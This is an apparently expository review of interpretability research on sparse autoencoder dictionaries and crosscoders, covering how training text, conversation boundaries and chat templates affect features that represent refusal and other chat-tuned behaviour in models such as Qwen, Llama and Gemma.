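Kazei intervened on Qwen3-1.7B using a dictionary that explained only half of the variance but contained a feature for the word "As", with which the model begins many refusals. Strengthening this feature changed the predicted first word to a refusal opening for all 30 questions tested, all of which the model would otherwise have answered wrongly. But only about a third of these openings led to a full refusal, and in the other cases the model went on to answer.

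That success also depends on the layer. After the last layer, the model only normalizes the activation and converts it into a score for each possible next token. A direction that raises the score of "As" in the base model will do the same in the chat model if this final conversion has changed little. The result shows that a base feature can still control a word, which is a weaker claim than that it represents refusal in both models. Intervening at a middle layer is a stronger test of whether a feature has kept its role, because many later layers process the change before it reaches the output.

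## Does the training text matter more than the model when a dictionary is built?

Researchers build a dictionary from the activations a model produces on some text, so they choose both the model and the text. One small experiment found that the text mattered more than the model for representing refusal. A dictionary trained on a base model and chat logs represented it better than one trained on the chat model and web text. Later work on other models also found that chat text helps, but it found large gains from giving the model one conversation at a time, and in some setups these were bigger than the gains from the text.

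### Web text and chat logs in one small model

Later in 2024, the four researchers who had run the July transfer tests trained four new dictionaries for Qwen1.5 0.5B. For both the base model and the chat model, they trained one dictionary on the Pile and one on the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. All four had the same settings, with 32,768 features, 400 million tokens of training text, and activations from a middle layer.

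The table shows how well each dictionary worked on the model it was trained on, measured on 20 samples of 2,048 tokens.

| Model | Training text | Test text | Active features per token | Rise in loss | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat logs | Chat logs | 57 | 0.390 | 96.2% | 81.2% |
| Chat | Web text | Chat logs | 75 | 0.502 | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Chat | Chat logs | Web text | 71 | 0.616 | 93.7% | 74.2% |
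| Chat | Web text | Web text | 63 | 0.280 | 97.1% | 80.8% |
| Base | Chat logs | Chat logs | 54 | 0.159 | 98.4% | 80.1% |
| Base | Web text | Web text | 56 | 0.274 | 98.1% | 79.3% |

Each of the chat model's dictionaries did better on the kind of text it was trained on. The web-text dictionary left 30 per cent more of the variance unexplained on chat logs than the chat-text dictionary did, and the chat-text dictionary left 35 per cent more unexplained on web text. Neither training text is better overall by these measures, so a researcher should choose the one closest to the text they want to study.

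### Reconstructing the refusal direction

The researchers then tested the dictionaries on the refusal direction. They took the chat model's activations at the last token of 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and computed the difference between the means:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They passed the same activations through a dictionary and took the difference between the mean reconstructions. The constant $b_d$ cancels, which leaves a sum over features:

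$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_{i,\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_{i,\text{harmless}}\right) W_{d,i}$$

The relative error is $\lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert^2 / \lVert r \rVert^2$. A good dictionary should achieve a small error with only a few features, because a person can't interpret hundreds of them.

The chat-text dictionary reconstructed the direction much more accurately. To see how many features each dictionary needed, the researchers ranked the features by the size of their coefficient in the sum, kept the top $k$ and refitted the coefficients. One feature from the chat-text dictionary did at least as well as 32 from the web-text dictionary. A better way of choosing the 32 might narrow this gap, since the features with the largest coefficients aren't always the best combination. The gap is still far larger than the difference in explained variance, which is averaged over all tokens, so the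 small share involved in refusals has little effect on it.

The researchers also looked at the three features with the largest coefficients in each dictionary. They searched about 4 million tokens of chat logs for the passages where each feature fired most strongly, and they describe these readings as shallow.

| Training text | Coefficient | Where the feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 1.55 | Template tokens after a harmful request, before a refusal |
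| Chat logs | 0.92 | The same, often when the request is sexual |
| Chat logs | −0.79 | Template tokens after a harmless request |
| Web text | 1.18 | Template tokens, often at the end of a reply |
| Web text | 0.99 | Newlines and some template tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Web text | −0.84 | Template tokens after a harmless request |

The web-text feature whose direction is closest to the refusal direction isn't in this table. It often fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seems to represent mentions of harm more than an upcoming refusal. Zhao and colleagues found a similar division, with harmfulness represented at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template.

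The researchers also applied the base model's dictionaries to the chat model's activations, using the same refusal direction. The most surprising result was that the dictionary trained on the base model and chat logs reconstructed this direction better than the one trained on the chat model and web text. One of its features was also closer to the direction than any feature in the other dictionary. This may be because LMSYS-Chat-1M contains many refusals by other chat models. A base model has to predict those refusals, so it may represent that one is coming even if it would not refuse by itself.

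The researchers put both kinds of text into Qwen's chat template, treating each web document as a user's message, so missing template tokens can't explain the result. But template tokens were probably still less frequent in the web text, because a web document of 1,000 tokens gets one set, whereas a conversation of the same length may have several. The web documents also rarely contained a request that a chat model would refuse, so the template tokens after them seldom represented a refusal. A further test supports this second explanation. A dictionary trained on 100 million tokens of users' instructions, with no replies, still beat the one trained on 400 million tokens of web text.

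The evidence comes from one very small model, with one dictionary for each combination of model and text. The test also favours chat text, because refusal happens in conversations. The web-text dictionary might well do better on a subject that is common in web pages and rare in chats.

### Why a dictionary misses rare subjects

A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training uses them where they reduce the error most. If a feature lowers the squared error by $e$ on every token where its subject appears, and the subject appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the feature lowers the average error by $p \times e$. If a refusal feature has an $e$ of 2 and applies to one web token in 50,000, it would lower the average error by 0.00004. A chemistry feature with an $e$ of 0.5 that applies to one token in 2,000 would lower it by 0.00025, so it gets a place first. In chat logs where the refusal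 feature applies to one token in 1,000, it would lower the average error by 0.002 and easily get a place.

The penalty for active features doesn't change this ranking much, since it applies to a feature only on the tokens where that feature fires. The number of places in the dictionary limits which features it can learn, so a larger dictionary could learn rarer features from the same text.

More text of the same kind may not help. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, varied the number of different activations while keeping the total amount of training fixed. A dictionary of about 32,000 features on Llama-3.1 8B, trained on 40 million activations used 32 times each, came within half a percentage point of the best explained variance in that series. A dictionary four times as large needed 160 million different activations.

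They point out that repeating activations can't add a feature that is absent from them. If a feature applies to a fraction $p$ of tokens and the tokens are independent, the chance that it never appears among $U$ activations is

$$(1-p)^U$$

With 40 million activations, a feature that applies to one token in 50,000 should appear about 800 times. One that applies to a single token in 100 million has a 67 per cent chance of never appearing. Tokens in real text aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide. A web-text dictionary may therefore lack a refusal feature even when its training text contains refusals, because they are too rare for the dictionary to learn one.

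The plateau in explained variance doesn't show whether a dictionary has such a feature, because a feature this rare hardly affects the average. Koriagin and colleagues also tested each dictionary on more text of the kind it was trained on (web pages, mathematics or Python code), with no conversations.

A small comparison in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* fits the same explanation. Arditi trained four dictionaries on layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with different text: web text alone, chat logs alone, a mixture of 70 per cent web text and 30 per cent chat logs, and that mixture with about 0.5 per cent misaligned examples added. The dictionary trained on web text alone had substantially fewer features related to misalignment. Chat logs worked well even without the misaligned examples. Arditi considers this result preliminary.

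OpenAI found misaligned persona features in GPT-4o with a dictionary trained only on pretraining text, so chat text isn't necessary for finding such features. That dictionary had 16 times as many features as Arditi's and was trained on about 200 times as many tokens. The larger dictionary and additional training text may have made up for the text being less suitable, though the two studies also used different models.

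### Training on one conversation at a time

Researchers usually prepare a dictionary's training text by joining documents end to end and cutting the result into blocks of equal length. A block can contain the end of one conversation and the start of another, and tokens in the second can attend to the first. *Breaking the Block* argues that this harms dictionaries for chat models. Its method, Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST), puts each conversation into the model's chat template and runs each conversation through the model separately. The researchers first posted the method in 2025 and presented the paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

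The argument concerns the gradient, which tells the training process how to change the dictionary's weights after each batch of activations. The paper writes the gradient for a joined block as the gradient from the conversation alone plus a disturbance from the unrelated text:

$$g_{\text{block}} = g_{\text{alone}} + \epsilon$$

It then measures how consistent the gradients are with a signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR):

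$$\mathrm{GSNR}(g) = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[g] \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}$$

If the disturbance averages to zero and is uncorrelated with $g_{\text{alone}}$, it adds to the variance without changing the numerator. For example, if the numerator is 4 and the variance without unrelated text is 8, the ratio is 0.5. If the unrelated text adds another 8 to the variance, the ratio falls to 0.25. Training can still reach the same solution, but it needs more steps.

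The measured ratios are similar to those in this example. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ratio at the first training step was 0.50 with separate conversations, 0.24 with conversations in blocks and 0.26 with web text in blocks.

To test whether unrelated text causes the drop, the researchers put 512 random tokens from another source in front of each conversation and changed nothing else. In Llama, the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.28 at the first step and from 0.37 to 0.20 at step 100. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 0.43 to 0.40 and from 0.28 to 0.20 at the same steps.

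This experiment covers only the first 100 of about 320,000 steps and reports only the ratio. It shows that unrelated text makes early gradients noisier. To find out how much worse the finished dictionary would be, someone would have to train one to the end with the random prefix and measure its errors.

A second experiment tested whether FAST's improvement came from longer contexts, since it allowed conversations of up to 8,192 tokens while the blocks had 2,048. The researchers limited FAST to 2,048 tokens for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The error on special tokens (the turn delimiters and role words) was still about six times lower than with blocks. Allowing 8,192 tokens reduced it by only about another 9 per cent. This small difference is expected, because 96.6 per cent of the conversations had no more than 2,048 tokens.

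### Gains from the text and from the boundaries

*Breaking the Block* compares training on web text in blocks, conversations in blocks, and separate conversations. In its main example, the errors for special tokens in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are 5.20, 1.51 and 0.65, respectively. These are base-2 logarithms, equivalent to errors of about 36.7, 2.8 and 1.6. Switching from web text to conversations therefore reduced the error 13-fold, and separating the conversations reduced it a further 1.8-fold.

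Not all of the paper's other results follow this pattern. In the table, a gain of 2× means the error halved. "Standard" means an SAE with a simple activity penalty, and the other type is JumpReLU.

| Model and layer | SAE type | Tokens | Gain from chat text | Further gain from separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 18 | Standard | Special | 13× | 1.8× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 18 | Standard | All | 1.4× | 1.1× |
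| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 18 | JumpReLU | Special | 17× | 3.2× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 18 | JumpReLU | All | 1.2× | 5.0× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 20 | JumpReLU | Special | 6.2× | 6.5× |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 14 | JumpReLU | Special | 1.7× | About 4,400× |

In the last row, almost all the improvement comes from separating the conversations. But in Qwen2.5-3B, separating them slightly increased the standard SAE's error over all tokens in five of six setups. These results don't support a general claim about whether the text or the boundaries matter more.

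The paper also leaves unclear what each step changes. It states that FAST uses the chat template, but not whether the blocks of conversations do, only that they come from the same dataset. If the blocks had no template, the second gain would include the effect of adding it. If they had one, the first gain would probably include the effect of the template as well as the text, since the paper doesn't mention wrapping the web documents. The experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B avoided this problem by putting both texts into the template.

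The gain of 4,400× may have a simpler cause than contamination. In Qwen2.5, a templated conversation begins with a start-of-turn token, which may act as an attention sink with a massive activation. The paper's feature strengths suggest this. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one feature of the FAST dictionary had an average strength of 426 on the start-of-turn token and 462 on "user", while no other feature exceeded 2.5 on either. A block usually starts in the middle of a conversation, so a dictionary trained on blocks would have few of these massive activations in its training data. The test conversations would still contain them, and that dictionary's errors in reconstructing them could account for most of the gain.

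The random prefix can't rule this out, because it also moves the start-of-turn token away from the first position. Measuring the errors again without the first few tokens would help separate the two explanations. If most of the gain disappeared, FAST would mainly be improving how well the dictionary reconstructs the start of a string.

Results for the model's predictions also suggest that reconstruction error can be misleading. The researchers used KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, to measure how much the reconstructions changed the predicted probabilities. FAST had the lowest overall divergence in 11 of 12 setups. The exception was layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, where FAST's error on special tokens was about 37 times lower than with training on blocks of conversations, but its divergence on those tokens was about 51 times higher. The outliers could explain this too, if reconstructing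 them well lowers the average error but does little to preserve the predictions.

Other aspects of the comparison make the size of FAST's advantage uncertain. The researchers tested on 5,000 held-out dialogues from their own collection, which favours dictionaries trained on conversations. They kept the penalty for active features the same, but their measures don't include how many features were active. In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the JumpReLU error was about 850,000 times smaller than the standard SAE's, so the JumpReLU dictionary may have used a very large number of features. They also trained each dictionary on only 41 million tokens, about 1 per cent of the smallest amount used for Gemma Scope. Small batches partly made up for this by allowing more updates per token, but FAST's advantage might still shrink with longer training.

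The paper's interpretability test gives some evidence that doesn't depend on the size of the errors. GPT-4o scored each feature from 1 to 5 for consistency across the five contexts that activated it most strongly. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 7.0 per cent of features from web text in blocks scored 4 or 5, compared with 10.2 per cent from conversations in blocks and 21.1 per cent from separate conversations. On this test, keeping conversations separate made more difference than switching from web text to conversations, although most features scored 3 or lower under every method.

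### Turning up features for special tokens

The researchers also tested whether changing features that fire on special tokens affected the answers. They ran 1,000 prompts and chose the strongest feature on each special token. They then steered the model along that feature's direction, with a coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and 200, while it answered ten other prompts.

The paper reports an inverted-U relationship, in which moderate coefficients improved the answers and high ones damaged them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, values of roughly 25 to 100 gave answers that the paper describes as more detailed and better structured. Higher values led to invented facts, repetition and sudden changes of language. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the useful range was only about 15 to 25.

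Scale may explain part of the difference between the models. The Qwen feature normally has a strength of about 40 on the start-of-turn token, so a coefficient of 25 is below its usual level. The Llama feature averages 4.4 on the token that opens a role header, so the same coefficient is almost six times its usual level.

The evidence that the answers improved is weak. The paper presents three of the ten prompts as case studies and describes the quality of the answers in words, without scores or independent raters. One prompt asked in Chinese for the main difference between a hammer and a magnet. Without steering, Qwen answered in a short paragraph that they differ in function and properties. With a steering coefficient of 100, it wrote definitions, a numbered list and a summary, and reached the same conclusion. The paper presents this as better reasoning, but the answer is mostly longer.

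The inverted U could also appear with many other directions. A small push might make answers longer or more formal, and a large enough push along almost any direction will make the model's output incoherent. A blind comparison with answers steered by random features of equal strength would show whether features for special tokens have a particular effect. The paper also suggests that features for special tokens encode essential reasoning abilities, but three examples can't establish this.

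### The text behind public dictionaries

Most researchers use a published dictionary, so they don't choose the text it was trained on. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 400 dictionaries for Gemma 2, nearly all of them trained on base models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Gemma 3 and includes a chat version for every base model. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the second collection in December with tools aimed at chatbot behaviour. The table compares both collections with Arditi's dictionaries.

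| Collection | Model | Training text | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, main part | Gemma 2 base models, 2B, 9B and 27B | Pretraining text | Plain, leaving out beginning, end and padding tokens |
| Gemma Scope, chat part | Gemma 2 9B chat model, three layers | The same pretraining text | Each document as a user's message, followed by the cue for a reply |
| Gemma Scope 2, base part | Gemma 3 base models, 270M to 27B | Pretraining text | Plain |
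| Gemma Scope 2, chat part | Gemma 3 chat models, 270M to 27B | The models' own replies to prompts from OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M | Not specified |
| Arditi's dictionaries | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | About 70% the Pile, 30% LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.5% misaligned examples | Not specified |

Researchers need the same details for other collections, such as Llama Scope (for Llama-3.1-8B) and Qwen-Scope (released in May 2026). *Breaking the Block* lists Llama Scope and Gemma Scope among the projects that tend to join documents into blocks.

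Researchers can easily misunderstand the chat part of the first Gemma Scope, because it was not trained on conversations. Lieberum and colleagues instead put the opening of a user's turn before each pretraining document and the cue for a reply after it. They excluded the opening tokens from the dictionary's training because these have much larger activations and are the same in every document. A researcher who applies the dictionary to those tokens is therefore using it on activations it was not trained to reconstruct.

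Lieberum and colleagues also tested how well the base dictionaries transfer to the Gemma 2 9B chat model. On 1,024 of its replies, the base dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than the chat dictionaries did, though they compared less favourably on FVU. The researchers speculate that tuning mostly reweights existing features and adds some chat features that have little effect on the next token. But the chat dictionaries may also lack many of those chat features, because they were trained on the same documents as the base dictionaries. The test therefore probably underestimates what a base dictionary misses compared with one trained on conversations.

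McDougall and colleagues instead continued training each matching base dictionary on the models' own replies to make the chat dictionary. Starting from the base dictionary makes the two easier to compare feature by feature, but a difference between them could come from the new text or from the chat model. In the first Gemma Scope, the two 9B dictionaries were trained on the same documents, so a difference is more likely to come from the model, though it could also come from the added template or from chance in training.

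## Does chat tuning create new features, and do they sit on template tokens?

Chat tuning seems to add a small number of features that the base model lacks, and many of them fire mostly on template tokens. The best evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B, where a dictionary of 73,728 features trained on the base and chat versions together contained 134 that belonged almost entirely to the chat model. About 40 per cent of those fired mainly on template tokens. Showing that they are new is harder, because some may be old features firing in new places, and others may exist only because the base model never learned what the template tokens mean.

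### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder as a way to compare two models. The researcher runs the same string through both models and takes the activation at the same token and layer from each. A single encoder reads the two activations together and gives each feature $j$ one strength:

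$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot x^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot x^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature then has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Because both models share the strength $f_j$, a feature that helps only with the chat model should end up with a base direction of almost zero length. The relative norm difference measures this:

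$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\big)}\right)$$

$\Delta_j$ is 1 when the base direction has zero length, 0.5 when the two lengths are equal, and 0 when the chat direction has zero length. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a feature chat-only if $\Delta_j$ is at least 0.9, meaning its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

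Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. The researchers couldn't readily interpret most of the exclusive features, although these seemed to be the ones tuning had added or removed.

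### How the training penalty can invent a chat-only feature

The original crosscoder minimizes the squared errors for both models plus an L1 penalty, which charges each active feature for its strength multiplied by the lengths of its two directions:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\big)$$

Minder and colleagues showed that this penalty can make a feature look chat-only when the base model has it too. They call one such error Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, but a size of 10 in the chat activation and only 4 in the base activation, and the feature fires with strength 1. If the base direction has length $b$, the base model's part of the loss is

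$$(4 - b)^2 + \lambda b$$

which is smallest at $b = 4 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 8$, the base direction shrinks to zero, while the chat direction only shrinks from 10 to 6. The norm difference is then 1, although the concept is 40 per cent as strong in the base model as in the chat model. The base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

The other error, Latent Decoupling, occurs when the two models use the same concept on partly different tokens. An accurate dictionary would have three features for the concept: one for the tokens where both models use it, one for the tokens where only the chat model does, and one for the tokens where only the base model does. But the crosscoder can instead use two features, one for all the tokens where the chat model uses the concept and one for all the tokens where the base model does. The table compares these dictionaries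 for a concept with strength 5, directions of length 1 and $\lambda = 1$.

| Where the concept is active | L1 penalty, three features | L1 penalty, two features | Active features, three features | Active features, two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Chat model only | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Base model only | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Both versions incur the same penalty, but the two-feature version uses one fewer dictionary entry. The resulting "chat-only" feature also fires on tokens where the base model represents the same concept.

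BatchTopK training removes the penalty on length. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert)$ and sets the others to zero, so about $k$ features are active per token on average. In the shrinkage example, training no longer pushes the base direction below its correct length of 4. In the decoupling example, the two-feature version uses two of the limited active places whenever both models contain the concept, so training favours a single shared feature.

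### Testing the candidates

Minder and colleagues also developed a test for false chat-only features, called Latent Scaling. It takes a feature's chat direction and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations on the tokens $t$ where the feature fires:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \big\lVert \beta f_{j,t}\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - x_t^{\text{base}} \big\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

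The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the concept is absent from the base model on those tokens, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

To find out which error occurred, the researchers replace the activations in this formula with either the other features' reconstruction or the part those features fail to reconstruct. A high ratio for the unreconstructed part indicates shrinkage. In the shrinkage example, the base value is 4/6 and the chat value is 10/6, so the ratio is 0.4, which is the concept's correct relative size. A high ratio for the reconstruction indicates decoupling, because other features already reconstruct the concept in the base model.

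The researchers trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of chat logs. Each crosscoder had about 100 active features per token. The researchers repeated the comparison on other pairs of models. In the table, a false feature is one that appears exclusive to the tuned model but has a ratio above 0.6.

| Original and tuned model | Exclusive features, L1 | False | Exclusive features, BatchTopK | False |
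|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, and a version with more reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | |

Most of the L1 crosscoder's apparent discoveries in Gemma were therefore errors. Its exclusive features were also harder to interpret when their ratios were high, while the BatchTopK features were about equally interpretable at all ratios.

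The count of 134 depends on the cutoff, so it is not a precise measure of what tuning added. In the same BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 features had a ratio below 0.2 and 979 had one below 0.4. BatchTopK also favours shared features when few features can be active at once. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total by 1.2, so it is chosen over a chat-only feature that reduces the chat model's error by 1.0. Minder and colleagues tried setting a separate limit on active features for each model. This produced more chat-only features, but it also increased decoupling, and the number of chat-only features that passed the test did not rise.

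Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found signs of the same competition in models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, where exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones. In tests with artificial data, exclusive features again fired more often when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but the two groups fired equally often when it had 4,096 places for 450. This is probably because a feature useful to only one model has to fire on many tokens, often for unrelated reasons, to get one of the limited places in the dictionary. A crosscoder could therefore miss a new feature that is specific and rare, such as one for an unusual kind of refusal.

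### What the chat-only features respond to

In Gemma, about 40 per cent of the 134 chat-only features fire mainly on template tokens, and 67 per cent of the 134 have at least a third of their firings there. This is a strong concentration, because template tokens make up only a small part of the training text. Comparing these percentages with those for shared features would show how unusual it is.

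Minder and colleagues wrote contrasting prompts to work out what individual features mean. The table gives three examples, with the highest strength each feature reached on a prompt.

| Feature | Share of firings on template tokens | Contrasting prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants a detailed answer | 93% | 82 for a detailed cake recipe, 20 for a super short one, 0 for one sentence |
| The user wants a summary | 50% | 101 for a request to summarize a text, 17 for a request to critique it |
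| The model lacks the information it needs | 39% | 52 for the current price of gold, 0 for what determines the price |

Other chat-only features fire after a joke, when the user states something false, or when the model has just refused. Several respond to different kinds of sensitive request. The researchers tested two of these by adding each feature's direction to the activations for the prompt "How do I make cheese?". With the harmful-request feature, the model first said that it couldn't give instructions and mentioned safety. With the stereotype feature, it first warned about harmful generalizations, though this needed five times the feature's highest normal strength. Both times it then explained how to make cheese. These features can therefore affect the reply in ways that match their meanings, but one prompt doesn't show how reliable the effect is.

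In the recipe example, the feature fires almost entirely on template tokens, and much more strongly for a detailed recipe than for a short one. Those tokens are the same in all the recipe prompts, so the feature must depend on the request. This agrees with the patching results of Leong and colleagues, in which template tokens collected information from the instruction.

### How much of the chat model's behaviour do the template tokens carry?

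To measure the effect on whole replies, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid model. They ran the text through the base model up to layer 13 and passed the resulting activations to the chat model's remaining layers. They then tried to repair the base activations by exchanging the base directions of a set $S$ of features for the chat directions:

$$x_S = x^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\big(d_j^{\text{chat}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big)$$

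The remaining KL divergence from the normal chat model's predictions shows how much the repair failed to restore.

In another version, they used the chat model's own activations on the template tokens instead of features, and kept base activations everywhere else. The average KL divergence was 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over the second to tenth tokens of the reply. They left out the first token because the model predicts it at a template token, where this version has an unfair advantage from using the chat model's exact activation. This worked about as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 features with the highest norm differences, although those features could act on every token.

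The baseline for these numbers is the KL divergence when the hybrid model receives unrepaired base activations. Some of the same researchers later ran tests on the same pair of models. Exchanging all of the crosscoder's features closed only about 60 per cent of this gap, and exchanging just the chat-specific ones closed 10 to 20 per cent. If the two sets of tests are comparable, patching the template tokens leaves perhaps 80 to 90 per cent of the gap.

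The template tokens therefore have a large effect for so few positions, but they don't carry most of the difference between the models. Much of the difference is also missing from the crosscoder. When the researchers restored only the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, this closed about 60 per cent of the gap as well. (The two effects overlap, so they can add up to more than 100 per cent.)

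### Did the tokens simply gain a meaning?

Chat tuning teaches a model what the delimiters mean, which the base model may never have learned. A crosscoder would need chat-only features to describe this change even if tuning had taught the model nothing else. The patching result is hard to interpret for the same reason, because patching replaces the base model's activations on unfamiliar tokens with activations that the chat model's later layers can use.

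This concern is realistic for Gemma 2 2B. Another group that trained a crosscoder on the same two models avoided the official template because it often broke the base model.

The feature for detailed answers shows that some chat-only features represent more than the meaning of a delimiter. But the base model may already represent a request for detail at the last word of the question or the full stop. Tuning would then have taught the model to copy that information to a new position. Latent Scaling would still give the feature a low ratio, because it uses the base model's activations only on the tokens where the feature fires.

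Results with more familiar tokens suggest that unfamiliar delimiters can't explain all the chat-only features. For the Llama models, Minder and colleagues replaced three of the template's special tokens with a blank line or a string of hash signs, because the embeddings of some template tokens differed greatly between the base and chat models. The BatchTopK crosscoders still found 97 chat-only features in the 8B model and 17 in the 1B model. These counts are lower than Gemma's, but several other settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how many of Gemma's features depend on its special tokens.

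The other group trained its crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B on text that marked the speakers with the plain words "User" and "Assistant". Of its 16,384 features, 265 (1.6 per cent) were chat-only, compared with 4.3 per cent in the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained with the template. They suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary may both have lowered the number. One of the 265 features fired at the end of an instruction, often just before the reply, so a feature for this point in a conversation doesn't require special tokens. However, this crosscoder also used the L1 penalty, and many of its chat-only features showed signs of shrinkage or decoupling.

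Chat data may also matter less than the Gemma results suggest. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues removed chat transcripts from their training text, the number of exclusive features fell by only about 20 per cent. They also used an L1 penalty, so some of the remaining features could be false.

The last two rows of the table of model pairs are consistent with the idea that much of the change comes from learning a format. In both pairs, the original model was already chat-tuned, and BatchTopK found no features exclusive to the newer model. But both kinds of extra training were narrower than chat tuning, so they may have changed the models less.

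A base model pretrained on many conversations with the real delimiters would provide a better test. If Gemma's template features appeared only because tuning gave the tokens a meaning, the equivalent features should be present in both this base model and its chat version. If they were present only in the chat version, tuning must have done more than introduce the tokens. The result would be harder to interpret if the base model had also learned to refuse requests and follow instructions from those conversations, because the two models would then share features for these behaviours too.

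Olmo 3, whose base model learned from conversations with blank lines instead of delimiters, could help separate the two kinds of learning. Researchers could train one crosscoder on conversations with blank lines and another on the same conversations with delimiters. Features that were chat-only with delimiters but not with blank lines would probably reflect the unfamiliar tokens. Features that were chat-only in both versions would be better candidates for ones that tuning created. However, blank lines are not the chat model's usual format, so some of its chat features might not activate without delimiters. If a feature disappeared in the blank-line version, researchers would need a further check, such as whether the chat model still answered normally.

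A simple control for the patching experiment is to use template activations from an unrelated conversation. These would still indicate to the later layers that a reply is due, but would contain the wrong information about the request. If they closed as much of the gap as the correct activations, the benefit would come mainly from the meaning of the tokens, whereas a much smaller effect would imply that the template tokens supply information about the particular request.

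### New features or old ones in new contexts?

In their feature drift hypothesis, Galichin and colleagues propose that tuning mostly changes when existing features fire. Chat-only features don't necessarily contradict this, because a crosscoder can classify an old feature as chat-only. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate new features from old ones that fire in new contexts.

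The reason becomes clear in a simplified case where a concept is either absent or present with size $\alpha$. They show that the Latent Scaling value is then

$$\beta_j = \alpha \times P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{feature active})$$

Suppose, as before, that tuning extends an apology feature from polite letters to harmful requests. An accurate crosscoder would have a shared feature for the letters and a chat-only feature for the harmful requests, both with the same direction. The base model's apology direction is inactive on the harmful requests, so the base value and the ratio are both 0, and the chat-only feature passes the test even though the base model already had the direction.

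Minder and colleagues found direct evidence of this kind of reuse. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, they identified 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only feature whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60 per cent of the pairs, the two features mostly fired in different contexts. The models apparently represent these concepts in the same way but use them at different times.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues showed with artificial data that reuse alone can make features appear exclusive to one model. They gave both models the same features but varied how often each feature was active in both at once. Features that were rarely active in both at once appeared exclusive, in similar numbers for each model. They had seen the same symmetry in real models, where the interpretable exclusive features of the base and tuned versions also fired in similar contexts, so reuse plausibly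 explains at least some of them. The Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder lacks this symmetry, with 134 chat-only features and only 5 base-only ones.

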